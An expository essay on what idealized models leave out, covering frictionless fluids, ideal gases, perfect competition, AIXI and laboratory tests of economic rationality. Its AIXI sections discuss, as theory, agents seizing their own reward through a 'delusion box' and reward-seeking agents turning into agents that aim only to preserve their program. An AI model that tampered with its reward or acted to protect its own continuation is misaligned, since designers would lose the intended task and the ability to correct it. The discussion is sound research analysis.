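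### A fluid without friction

Viscosity is the friction between neighboring layers of a fluid. It makes honey pour slowly, but in air and water it is so small that the first theories of fluid motion left it out. In a fluid with no viscosity, a submerged body moving at a steady speed meets no resistance.

The reason is that the energy would have nowhere to go. If the body moves at speed U and the fluid resists with a force D, whoever pulls the body supplies energy at the rate DU. A real fluid turns that energy into heat, but a fluid without friction cannot. Nor does the energy build up as motion in the fluid, because the pattern of flow around the body stays the same from one moment to the next and dies away too quickly with distance to carry energy off. So DU is zero, and since the body is moving, D must be zero. (Boats are an exception, because the waves they make on the surface can carry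 energy away.)

*Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) describes how reluctantly people accepted that a frictionless fluid exerts no drag. In 1745 Leonhard Euler found that the drag vanished if he followed the fluid all the way past the body. He decided that the calculation should stop partway for air and water, and accepted zero resistance only for exotic fluids such as the ether that supposedly surrounded the planets. Jean-Charles Borda derived the result from an energy argument in 1766, but offered it as an example of how not to use the conservation of energy. Two years later Jean le Rond d'Alembert considered a body whose front and back are mirror images, showed that the pressures on the two halves cancel, and called the result "a singular paradox which I leave to future Geometers to elucidate". Adhémar de Saint-Venant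 first proved it for bodies of any shape in 1846, and traced it to the missing friction.

The mathematics correctly described an ideal fluid, which does not exist. Everyone already knew that water resists a moving body, and Grimberg and colleagues think this knowledge made it harder to see that the ideal fluid was different from a real one.

### Why a small viscosity is not negligible

Saint-Venant's explanation was puzzling because the viscosity of air hardly seems large enough to matter. The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl acknowledged this difficulty in a 1904 paper. He wrote that friction in a sufficiently fast flow "appears entirely negligible" compared with the terms in the equation that grow with the square of the speed (*Translation of Prandtl's original paper on the boundary layer*, 2026).

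Prandtl (1904), in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, argued that viscosity cannot be neglected near a solid surface. Fluid touching the surface sticks to it, so the speed rises from zero to its full value across a thin region now called the boundary layer. The frictional force on each square meter of surface is the viscosity multiplied by the rate at which speed changes with distance from the surface. In a thin layer that rate is very high, so even a small viscosity produces a noticeable force.

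In a wind of 10 meters per second, the boundary layer on a flat plate is about 4 millimeters thick half a meter from the plate's front edge. Its thickness is proportional to the square root of the viscosity. If the air had a hundredth of the viscosity, the layer would be ten times thinner and the speed would change ten times more steeply across it, so the friction would fall only by a factor of 10, as long as the flow in the layer stayed smooth.

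That friction would still disappear if the viscosity kept falling toward zero. But most of the drag on a blunt body such as a ball comes from low pressure behind it, which the boundary layer causes, as John Anderson explains in Physics Today (2005). Air speeds up as it passes around the front of the ball and slows down toward the back, where the pressure rises again. Without friction, the air would have just enough speed to keep moving against the rising pressure, and the pressure behind the ball would balance the pressure in front. Because friction slows the air in the boundary layer, that air stalls and leaves the surface, forming a wake in which the pressure stays low.

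Prandtl checked this in a water tank one and a half meters long, using flakes of iron ore to make the flow visible. He cut a slot in a cylinder and sucked water in through it, which removed the boundary layer on one side. The flow on that side then followed the surface as far as the slot, although very little water entered the cylinder.

The drag on a smooth ball 7 centimeters across, moving through air at 10 meters per second, is about a tenth of a newton. Making the air ten times as viscous would change the drag by only about a fifth. In much less viscous air, the boundary layer would become turbulent and the drag would drop sharply, but measurements give no sign that it would then approach zero. In theory, a fluid with zero viscosity exerts no drag on a ball moving through it at constant speed, so the limit property (drag as viscosity approaches zero) differs from the property of the limit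 system (drag at zero viscosity).

*Resolution of d'Alembert's paradox using slip boundary conditions* (2022) uses computer simulations to separate the effect of surface friction from that of viscosity in the rest of the fluid. The simulated fluid could slip past a cylinder, and the friction at the cylinder's surface could be adjusted. Once that friction was large enough, the drag agreed with experiments, and more friction made little difference. An engineer calculating the drag therefore needs to include some surface friction but does not need to know exactly how much.

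### A gas that cannot condense

A household refrigerator pumps a fluid, often isobutane, around a loop. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which becomes hot, gives off heat to the kitchen and turns into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow tube into a region of low pressure, where some of it evaporates at once and the mixture becomes very cold. The rest evaporates as it takes heat from the food compartment. Evaporating a kilogram of isobutane takes about 350 kilojoules, while warming a kilogram of the vapor by 10 degrees takes less than 20, so most of the cooling comes from evaporation.

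An ideal gas cannot condense. When a substance condenses, its liquid and vapor coexist at the same temperature and pressure but with different densities, whereas PV = nRT allows only one density for each temperature and pressure. Physically, the molecules of an ideal gas do not attract one another, so nothing holds them together as a liquid.

An ideal gas would not get cold in the narrow tube either. Engineers call this step throttling: a fluid passes from high pressure to low through a constriction, without exchanging heat or driving a machine. The fluid behind a portion of gas pushes it through and does work P₁V₁ on it, and the portion does work P₂V₂ on the fluid ahead. If U is the energy of the molecules, then

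$$U_1+P_1V_1=U_2+P_2V_2$$

In an ideal gas, U depends only on the temperature, because the energy does not depend on how far apart the molecules are. PV equals nRT, so it also depends only on the temperature. U + PV can therefore be the same before and after only if the temperature is the same.

Real molecules attract one another, so they lose speed as they move apart. For a thin gas that obeys van der Waals's equation, the change in temperature for each unit of change in pressure is

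$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta P}\approx\frac{1}{C_P}\left(\frac{2a}{RT}-b\right)$$

where C_P is the heat capacity of a mole of gas at constant pressure. If the attraction term is the larger one, a drop in pressure cools the gas. For nitrogen at 300 K, the formula gives about 0.24 degrees of cooling for each 0.1 MPa, and the measured value is slightly above 0.2. Hydrogen and helium have such weak attraction that they get warmer at room temperature.

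The formula does not contain the density. As the gas gets thinner, PV = nRT becomes more accurate, but the cooling per unit of pressure drop approaches a fixed nonzero value. (The total cooling does become small, because a thin gas has little pressure to lose.) Even for nitrogen at atmospheric pressure, where the ideal gas law predicts the density almost exactly, it predicts none of this cooling.

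Some refrigerators work on ideal-gas principles. In the cooling systems of many airliners, air loses energy as it expands and drives a turbine. In a perfect turbine, an ideal gas with the heat capacity of air would cool from 300 K to about 246 K as its pressure halved. Leaving out the attraction between molecules hardly affects the explanation of these refrigerators, though it ruins the explanation of another kind.

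### When competition makes things worse

Under the assumptions of perfect competition, a market reaches an efficient outcome, in which no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. One of those assumptions is that all the costs of production fall on the people who trade. The theorem of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956, implies that if one condition for efficiency remains unmet, moving a real market closer to perfect competition in other ways may not improve it.

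Pollution is a simple example. Suppose buyers will pay 100 − Q for the last of Q units, each unit costs its producer 20, and making it does 40 worth of damage to people downwind. The full cost of a unit is 60, so production should stop when 100 − Q = 60, at an output of 40.

Competing firms ignore the damage and expand until the price equals their own cost of 20, which gives an output of 80. A monopolist also ignores the damage, but extra sales lower the price on everything it sells. Its revenue is (100 − Q)Q, so one more unit adds 100 − 2Q to revenue. The monopolist stops when this equals its cost of 20, at an output of 40, which happens to be the best output for society.

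| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 40 | 80 |
| Price | 60 | 20 |
| Buyers' gain over the price they pay | 800 | 3,200 |
| Profit | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pollution damage | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Welfare (gain plus profit, less damage) | 800 | 0 |

Breaking up the monopoly destroys the whole benefit of the market. In Cournot's model, welfare falls gradually as firms are added, from 711 with two firms to 600 with three and 145 with twenty. The price converges to its competitive level, as the theory predicts, but welfare moves away from its maximum.

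Taxing the pollution can also reduce welfare. The standard remedy, a tax of 40 per unit, works perfectly in the competitive market, where output falls to 40 and welfare rises from 0 to 800. The monopolist, however, would cut output from 40 to 20, and welfare would fall from 800 to 600. Introducing both competition and the tax leaves welfare at 800, but introducing only one reduces it.

The two faults cancel exactly with these numbers, which would be a coincidence in real life. If the damage were 10 per unit, competition would raise welfare from 2,000 to 2,400. Competition raises welfare only if the damage is below 20 per unit. O'Reilly's textbook section *Market Structure and Externalities* states that a competitive market always produces too much of a polluting good, while a market without competition may produce too much or too little. Anyone recommending competition therefore needs to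 measure the damage first.

According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, James Buchanan argued in 1969 that policymakers should charge firms for the full damage of pollution only in competitive markets. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied the American cement industry, where firms have some power over prices. They found that charging for the full damage of emissions could reduce welfare, partly because it worsened the effects of that power and partly because production and its emissions could move abroad.

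In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey, one of the theorem's two discoverers, answers the objection that it does not apply when a distorted part of the economy has no connection with the rest. He accepts this but knows of few demonstrated cases of such isolation. In his example from the 1956 paper, a country imports two goods and cannot remove the tariff on one of them. The best policy for the other may be a higher tariff, a lower one or even a subsidy, depending on which goods people use together. If the fixed tariff is on printers, for instance, a subsidy on ink might undo some of the harm.

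Lipsey thinks economists can still give advice, because they can find improvements in particular situations by combining models with evidence and a good deal of judgment. He also thinks the case for markets does not depend on perfect competition, since one can argue that markets coordinate an economy better than any known alternative without claiming that the result is the best possible.

### A market of rational traders is not a rational trader

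Economists often treat a whole market as one homo economicus with a single set of consistent preferences. This simplification ignores the differences between traders, and it can fail even if every trader is perfectly rational.

Clara lives mainly on bread and Dan mainly on apples. Each has $24 to spend, and each buys more variety when their usual food is cheap.

| Prices | Clara buys | Dan buys | Together |
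|---|---|---|---|
| Apple $1, loaf $2 | 12 loaves | 10 apples, 7 loaves | 10 apples, 19 loaves |
| Apple $2, loaf $1 | 7 apples, 10 loaves | 12 apples | 19 apples, 10 loaves |

At the first prices, Clara and Dan spend $48 between them, although the combined purchases in the second row would have cost only $39. At the second prices they again spend $48, although the purchases in the first row would have cost only $39. A single shopper who did this would prefer each basket to the other. But neither Clara nor Dan is inconsistent. Clara's second basket would have cost $27 at the first prices, which is more than she had, and the same is true of Dan's first basket at the second prices.

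Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that individual rationality guarantees little about demand in a whole economy. They considered economies in which people pay for what they buy by selling what they own. Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell, at a given set of prices. If everyone is rational and has ordinary preferences, excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change, it stays the same if all prices double, and its total value is zero because everyone spends exactly what they earn. Except at prices close to zero, any pattern with these properties is the excess demand of some economy of rational people, provided that it has at least as many people as goods.

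A theory in which every individual is a homo economicus therefore does not guarantee that there is only one set of prices at which supply equals demand, or that prices will settle there. Debreu and Scarf's theorem still holds, but in some economies the core shrinks toward several separate outcomes. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that economists can recover some predictions, and so test the model, by collecting data on individual incomes.

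AI alignment researcher John Wentworth found that an ideal financial market need not have a utility function, as he describes in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He had looked for one because nobody can extract free money from such a market. Circular preferences let others extract free money from an agent, so people often infer that a system without this weakness must be maximizing some expected utility.

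In one example, the traders in a market hold a total of 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. The rate at which they will exchange one for the other depends on which traders have become rich. Suppose there are two traders, one who always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and another who does the reverse. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the first trader owns five sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. An agent with a single utility function for the total holdings would have only one rate for those holdings. Yet once the traders have made every worthwhile exchange among themselves, an outsider still can't take shares from them without giving something in return, because no trader will accept a trade that leaves them worse off.

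The problem disappears if everyone divides their wealth in the same way, since it then makes no difference who is rich. Wentworth also thinks that if markets avoid exploitation without maximizing utility, the theory of ideal agents needs revising. Markets' departure from the norm of maximizing utility can count as evidence against it because they achieve what the norm was supposed to secure, although a real system's departure from a norm ordinarily wouldn't.

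### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what AIXI leaves out by comparing two imaginary characters. One of them, Alexei, resembles AIXI. He is playing a video game, he can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, with no controller or screen separating her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot keep a complete model of it in her head, and its true description is not among her hypotheses. She is made of the same material as everything else, so both she and other things can alter her mind. Demski and Garrabrant call her an embedded agent. They think AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but that nobody has a good theory of Emmy.

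Even the idea of choosing is difficult for Emmy. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and can predict her own behavior. To compare the two, she has to ask what would happen if she took each. If she already knows that she will not take the $10, the probability of taking it is zero, and the usual formula for her expected payoff from taking it divides zero by zero.

Using logic in place of probability can make things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for a proof of what each choice would pay. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program proved the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing," it would take the $5. The second half of the sentence would then be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.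 So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses treat its action as an input from outside, so it can evaluate each action without first predicting which one it will choose. This separation between agent and environment is unrealistic, but it makes AIXI's choice well defined.

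AIXI's model separates the agent from its environment, which leaves out the side effects of thinking. Researchers illustrated this with a game in which two players receive 2 each if they cooperate. A machine could get 3 by cheating, but working out how to cheat would heat its processor. The other player has a thermometer and stops cooperating whenever the processor gets hot, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl runs its enormous search in every cycle, whatever it decides, so it gets 1, while a trivial program that always cooperates gets 2.

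### The anvil problem

Suppose engineers build a machine that behaves very much like AIXI and give it a robot arm. It can learn that anvils crush things, including computers. But all of its hypotheses treat its next action as an input from outside the world, even if the computer that chooses the action is under the anvil. AIXI cannot represent the idea that this computer is doing its thinking, so critics worry that the machine might drop an anvil on its own processor to see what happens.

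Hutter has maintained that AIXI would not do this. Many people have believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they mostly stayed alive. One answer is that people also feel pain, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give a robot something similar by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage, though they would have to foresee which kinds of damage matter.

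Cole Wyeth has offered a partial defense of AIXI, after he and Hutter realized that they had different versions of the agent in mind. The versions differ in what AIXI does after someone has tampered with it and made it take an action it would not have chosen. In the usual version, AIXI remembers the action and carries on, but it learns nothing about its own vulnerability because it does not treat the action as evidence about how its environment works.

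In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores the record of its actions and works out what it would have chosen at each point. If it can see its own arm, it notices when the arm does something it didn't choose. The tampering then looks like part of the environment that sometimes stops its choices from taking effect. Wyeth proved that this agent, when tampered with, gets the same expected reward as an ordinary AIXI in a world where the tampering is part of the environment. If engineers begin with small, reversible changes to the processor, the agent can learn which physical events interfere with its choices. It can then infer that an anvil dropped on the processor would interfere with them permanently.

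The reply works only if those lessons come before any serious accident. The proof also applies to exact AIXI and to tampering that a program could simulate. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, and after an upgrade it might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering. Wyeth could not establish how such a machine would behave.

### The delusion box

An agent can also go wrong by taking control of its own reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace its inputs with any others it chooses. An agent like AIXI would set its reward to 1, the maximum, in every cycle.

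The agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box and r the average reward it expects, in a world with a box, if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if every world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

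If honest work yields a reward r of 0.5, the threshold is about 67 percent. If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent. As the agent becomes surer that the box is real, its confidence passes the threshold for any r below 1.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. The first tries to bring about a particular observation, and it would use the box because the box can supply that observation. The second tries to predict its observations correctly and would use the box to make them predictable. The third seeks knowledge and would not use the box, which would show it only what it had written itself, so it has a reason to keep looking at the world. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and support them with arguments that are not full proofs.

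This scenario does not require the agent to be part of the world. The box belongs to the environment, so AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. The problem comes from assuming that the reward channel measures what the designers wanted, and placing AIXI inside its world would not correct that assumption.

Ring and Orseau model an agent whose environment can read and rewrite its program. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the original program is one that never gets any reward, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. It can get the maximum reward for as long as it survives, so its only remaining goal is to survive. AIXI, whose program is outside the world it acts on, may be careless about the machine that runs it, so the two models give opposite predictions about how a reward-seeking machine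 would treat its own hardware.

### Other AIXIs

If two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has a hypothesis that describes its environment exactly, because AIXI is incomputable. The theorems about how well AIXI learns assume that one of its hypotheses is true, so they do not show that either player will learn to predict the other. The players might still do well in a particular game. Models of perfect competition routinely contain any number of copies of homo economicus, but an economist could not rely on those theorems to model a market of AIXIs.

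An obvious remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but apparently no one had analyzed it in detail.

In a very simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model never reliably predicts with certainty that the next reward will equal the action. The probability the model assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because a short program describes the environment and keeps a fixed share of the weight whatever the actions are.

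The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and no program can generate the sequence the adversary needs. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence if it chose its own actions. It is not known whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Normalizing the Solomonoff prior is a small mathematical change that gives a much better result. The prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one because some programs stop printing, and normalizing scales them up until they add up to one. In the earlier example, the probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08 for the two continuations become 0.6 and 0.4. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the normalized model learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing output, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Together, the two results imply that the original model's lasting error in the test case comes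 from the probability it assigns to the sequence stopping next, not to the wrong reward. Nobody has extended the positive result to environments with randomness.

Reflective AIXI avoids the original problem with a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, builds on this idea. Its agents predict their own actions as part of the universe and can come to predict one another consistently, though they still have unlimited computing power.

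### Where each model can still be used

Each of these omissions ruins the answers to some questions and leaves others alone.

| Model | What it leaves out | Questions it gets wrong or cannot answer | Questions it can still answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid without viscosity | Friction at the surface | How much drag there is, and where the flow leaves the body | Pressure and speed outside the boundary layer, while the flow follows the surface |
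| Ideal gas | Attraction between molecules | Whether a gas condenses or cools when throttled | Pressure in a thin gas, and cooling in a turbine |
| Perfect competition | Costs that fall on outsiders | Whether more competition raises welfare | How the number of sellers affects the price |
| Market as one rational trader | Differences in taste and wealth | How total demand responds to prices | How the market behaves if everyone would spend an extra dollar alike |
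| AIXI | The agent's place in the world | Whether it would protect its own hardware | What to do in a game that cannot affect the player, such as chess |
| AIXI | The difference between the reward signal and what designers want | Whether it would do the intended task | Which behavior produces the highest expected signal |

In the first row, engineers can use Prandtl's theory to tell where the frictionless equations apply, an advantage the other rows mostly lack. They solve those equations for the outer flow and use the results to work out what happens in the boundary layer, which has almost no effect on the outer flow unless it separates. An economist who sets a distorted market aside has no similar assurance that the idealized theory applies to the rest of the economy.

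Someone who uses AIXI to reason about a real machine could try to draw a similar line. Engineers might protect the machine's sensors, power supply and reward signal, through which it interacts with the world, and treat everything else as separate from the machine. That seems reasonable for a chess program, which cannot find out that its power supply exists, but less so for a machine that learns more and acts more widely, because such a machine will discover more ways to reach its own hardware and become surer that they work. As a machine's ability to learn gets closer to AIXI's, the machine may fit AIXI's assumption that an agent is separate from its environment less and less well, whereas smoothing a slope brings it closer to the frictionless plane in every respect that matters to the model.

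## Laboratory tests of ideals in physics and economics

Smoothing a slope makes a sliding block behave more like one on a frictionless plane, but it usually makes no difference to a rolling ball. Galileo's experiment with rolling balls supported the form of the law of falling bodies, even though a rolling ball accelerates two sevenths less than an object sliding without friction.

### Galileo's rolling ball

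In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo described a wooden board about 12 cubits (six or seven meters) long, with a groove slightly wider than a finger. He lined the groove with polished parchment, raised one end of the board by one or two cubits and let a bronze ball roll down. To time the ball, he let a thin jet of water run into a glass during the descent and weighed the water. The ball covered a quarter of the length in half the time. Galileo reported that distance grew with the square of the time on every slope he tried, and that repeated timings never differed by more than a tenth of a pulse-beat.

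Many twentieth-century historians did not believe Galileo. Alexandre Koyré listed the sources of error in such crude equipment and argued that results this perfect had to be inaccurate. In 1961 the historian Thomas Settle rebuilt the experiment with equipment Galileo could have had. As *The much-discussed experience of the inclined plane* recounts, he rolled a billiard ball down an 18-foot plank tilted by 3°44′. He timed the ball with water that drained from a pot through a glass tube at 19.5 milliliters per second, starting and stopping the flow with a finger. A tenth of a second corresponded to about 2 milliliters.

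The last column below shows how much water Settle should have collected if distance grows with the square of the time. It takes his 13-foot run as the standard, as he did.

| Distance (feet) | Water collected (ml) | Expected from the square law (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 90.2 |
| 13 | 84 | 84 |
| 10 | 72 | 73.7 |
| 7 | 62 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 52 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The largest discrepancy is 1.7 milliliters, or less than a tenth of a second. Each figure summarizes between 6 and 15 runs.

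Ronald Naylor repeated the experiment in 1973 and objected that Settle had made it too easy. Settle's ball ran along the edges of a narrow groove, whereas Galileo's groove was wide enough to hold the ball. The parchment lining Galileo's groove would also have come in pieces no longer than about three feet, so his ball would have bumped over the joints. The groove's width is a weak objection, because a quarter-inch groove hardly changes the acceleration of a ball more than two inches across, but the joints are harder to dismiss. *The much-discussed experience of the inclined plane* suggests, as a guess, that Galileo would have sanded them.

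In *Reconstructing Galileo's Inclined Plane Experiments*, Schirripa Spagnolo, Satta and colleagues (2025) tested a water clock separately. They let water run for a fixed time and weighed it, repeating this 50 times for each interval. At 10 seconds, single measurements varied by 1.9 percent, or about 0.2 seconds. They concluded that Galileo could have reached a precision of a tenth of a second only by repeating his runs and combining the results.

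However, averaging does not correct for changes in the flow. Their figures imply a flow of 6.60, 6.35 and 6.29 grams per second in the trials of 2.5, 4.9 and 14.9 seconds, but only 5.65 in the 10-second trial. A clock calibrated on the other trials would have measured those 10 seconds as about 9. Galileo needed only the ratios between times, so such a change would not have mattered if the flow stayed steady while he compared two distances.

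The constant in the law is a separate matter. A ball that rolls without slipping has to spin faster as it speeds up, and friction where it touches the slope makes it spin. If that friction is a force F acting uphill, then ma = mg sin θ − F. The same force turns the ball. For a solid ball, F has to equal (2/5)ma for the spin to keep pace with the speed, and combining the two equations gives

$$a=\frac{5}{7}\,g\sin\theta$$

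On Settle's slope, the frictionless formula predicts an acceleration of 64 centimeters per second squared. Rolling reduces this to about 45, and Settle's longest runs give about 43. The remaining difference corresponds to the ball losing about 5 percent of its energy to rolling resistance.

The factor 5/7 is constant throughout the descent, so it cancels out of the ratio of two distances on the same slope. It also doesn't depend on the ball's mass or radius. Galileo could therefore establish the square law without knowing about the factor, and his tests could not have revealed it.

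Reducing friction does not remove the error at first either. The ball rolls as long as the coefficient of friction μ is at least (2/7) tan θ, which is about 0.02 on Settle's plank, and while it rolls, its acceleration is 5/7 of g sin θ regardless of the friction. Below that value, the ball slips and follows the formula for a sliding block, so further smoothing brings it closer to the ideal. The control parameter is still μ/tan θ, but it affects the error only below 2/7.

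### Chamberlin's classroom and Smith's auctions

To test perfect competition in a laboratory, an experimenter has to know what prices each buyer and seller would accept. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin reported on 46 such markets in his classroom. Each student had a card showing the most they could pay, or the least they could accept, for one unit of an imaginary good. The students walked around and haggled in pairs. In 42 of the markets they traded more units than the competitive model predicts, and in the other four they traded the predicted number.

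Trades beyond the number at which supply equals demand are a sign of waste. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, explains this with a market in which the maximum prices on the buyers' cards run from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the minimum prices on the sellers' cards are the same. Supply equals demand at $2.00, where six pairs trade and gain a combined $7.50. If each buyer instead traded with the seller whose card had the same price, all eleven pairs would trade and nobody would gain anything.

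Vernon Smith kept the cards but had traders call out bids and offers to the whole room, where anyone could accept them. This is a double auction, but unlike in the one in the theorem described earlier, each trade happens at its own price. Smith also reopened each market several times with the same cards, so that traders could learn.

In the market with the $2.00 equilibrium, the average price was $1.80 in the first period, $1.86 in the second and $2.02 or $2.03 after that. Smith measured the spread of prices around the prediction as a percentage of the predicted price, and it fell from 11.8 to 3.5 percent over five periods. In a market of economics graduate students, it fell to 0.6 percent. Prices approached the prediction in eight of his ten tests.

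In one of the two exceptions, every seller's card showed $3.10, which was also the predicted price, so sellers would earn nothing by trading at that price. They held out for more, and prices settled about 20 cents above the prediction. The profits in these markets were imaginary. When Smith repeated the test with real money, including a 5-cent payment that seems to have served as a normal profit, every trade in the third period was at $3.10. In the other exception, only sellers could call out prices. After an expensive first period, buyers refused high offers, and prices stayed below the prediction.

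These markets violated several assumptions Knight had listed for perfect competition. Nobody knew anyone else's card, and there were few enough traders that one person could affect the price. Smith's results suggest that in a double auction the model's prediction does not depend on those assumptions, but they do not show whether it depends on traders being rational.

### Traders who choose at random

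In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs that named random prices and learned nothing. Ladley (2012) describes the setup in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, and the programs drew whole-number prices from 1 to 200. Some programs could name any price in that range, even one that would lose them money, while others drew only from prices that would not cause a loss.

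The programs that avoided losses achieved close to 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as business students trading under the same rules. The programs that could make losses achieved no more than about 90 percent.

Avoiding losses isn't enough to explain this, because traders could avoid losses and still make the eleven worthless trades in Smith's example. The auction makes that outcome very unlikely. A buyer with a $3.25 card who bids at random between zero and $3.25 will bid above $2.00 about 38 percent of the time, while a buyer with a $1.75 card never will. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, and most mistakes involve people with little at stake. If the $1.75 buyer takes the place of the $2.00 buyer, the total gains from trade fall by 25 cents out of $7.50.

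Gode and Sunder's result supports using the competitive model to predict market outcomes. If random traders capture nearly all the gains from trade, economists can expect people to do the same without first showing that people are good at maximizing anything. But the result also undercuts the usual explanation that markets are efficient because traders are rational. An efficient market is poor evidence of rational traders, since random traders achieve nearly the same efficiency.

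Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the programs were more rational than Gode and Sunder recognized. Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint that the market imposed. But a market's organizers do not know what a good is worth to each buyer, and they have no reason to stop buyers from bringing more money than the good is worth to them. A buyer who never pays more than a good is worth to her shows a basic form of rationality. This correction is fair, but a trader who only avoids losses still has far fewer abilities than homo economicus, who would choose the best bid available.

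Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the programs' prices converged. The range of prices tends to narrow within a period because the traders with the most extreme cards drop out and only those near the equilibrium remain, but the programs start over when the next period begins. In typical periods the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from past bids and offers.

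*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) describes a market designed so that this narrowing could not happen. Whenever a trader used up a chance to buy or sell at a certain value, the computer immediately gave that chance to someone else, so supply and demand never shrank. The random programs' prices did not converge in about 1.5 million trades under each set of conditions.

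When people traded, prices did converge. Sixteen students from the California Institute of Technology took part in each of three sessions. In the first stretch of trading in one session, the average price fell from 81 over the first hundred trades to 63 over the last 93, and the variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. The simple competitive prediction was 55 to 60. Another session had the same prediction, but prices settled near 76. A model that accounted for how often each buying or selling opportunity came up fitted both results better, but the researchers could calculate its prediction only after trading ended.

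Shyam Sunder later drew a similar distinction in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), between market outcomes that are robust and those that are sensitive to the traders' intelligence. In these experiments, efficiency was mostly robust, while stable prices were sensitive to the traders' intelligence, although a simple learning rule was enough to produce them.

### Choices between gambles

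Random traders can make a market look rational, so economists have to test homo economicus on individual choices. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test in 1953. Leonard Savage later presented the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets. The prizes below are in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
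| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often prefer D to C because a 10 percent chance of 500 million seems better than an 11 percent chance of 100 million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

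The algebra gives the same result. If u is the value a person puts on each prize, preferring A to B means that

$$0.11\,u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring D to C means that the left side is smaller than the right. No values of u satisfy both inequalities. Choosing A and D violates the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse a preference, so it counts against the broad homo economicus, who can want anything but must be consistent. It is not evidence against selfishness, since a perfectly selfish person could make the same choices.

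Savage himself chose A and D when Allais first asked him. After laying out the tickets, he decided his second choice had been a mistake. Allais thought both choices were reasonable. Counting the people who choose A and D cannot settle which man was right.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of 72 people, 82 percent preferred a guaranteed 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. When the researchers removed a 66 percent chance of 2,400 from both options, 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. The prizes were imaginary, though large compared with a typical family's monthly income of about 3,000 pounds.

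Another pair of questions showed that people's choices could depend on how the options were described. In one, people imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In the other, they imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offered the same totals: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84 percent took the certain option in the first question, and 69 percent gambled in the second. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and give losses more weight.

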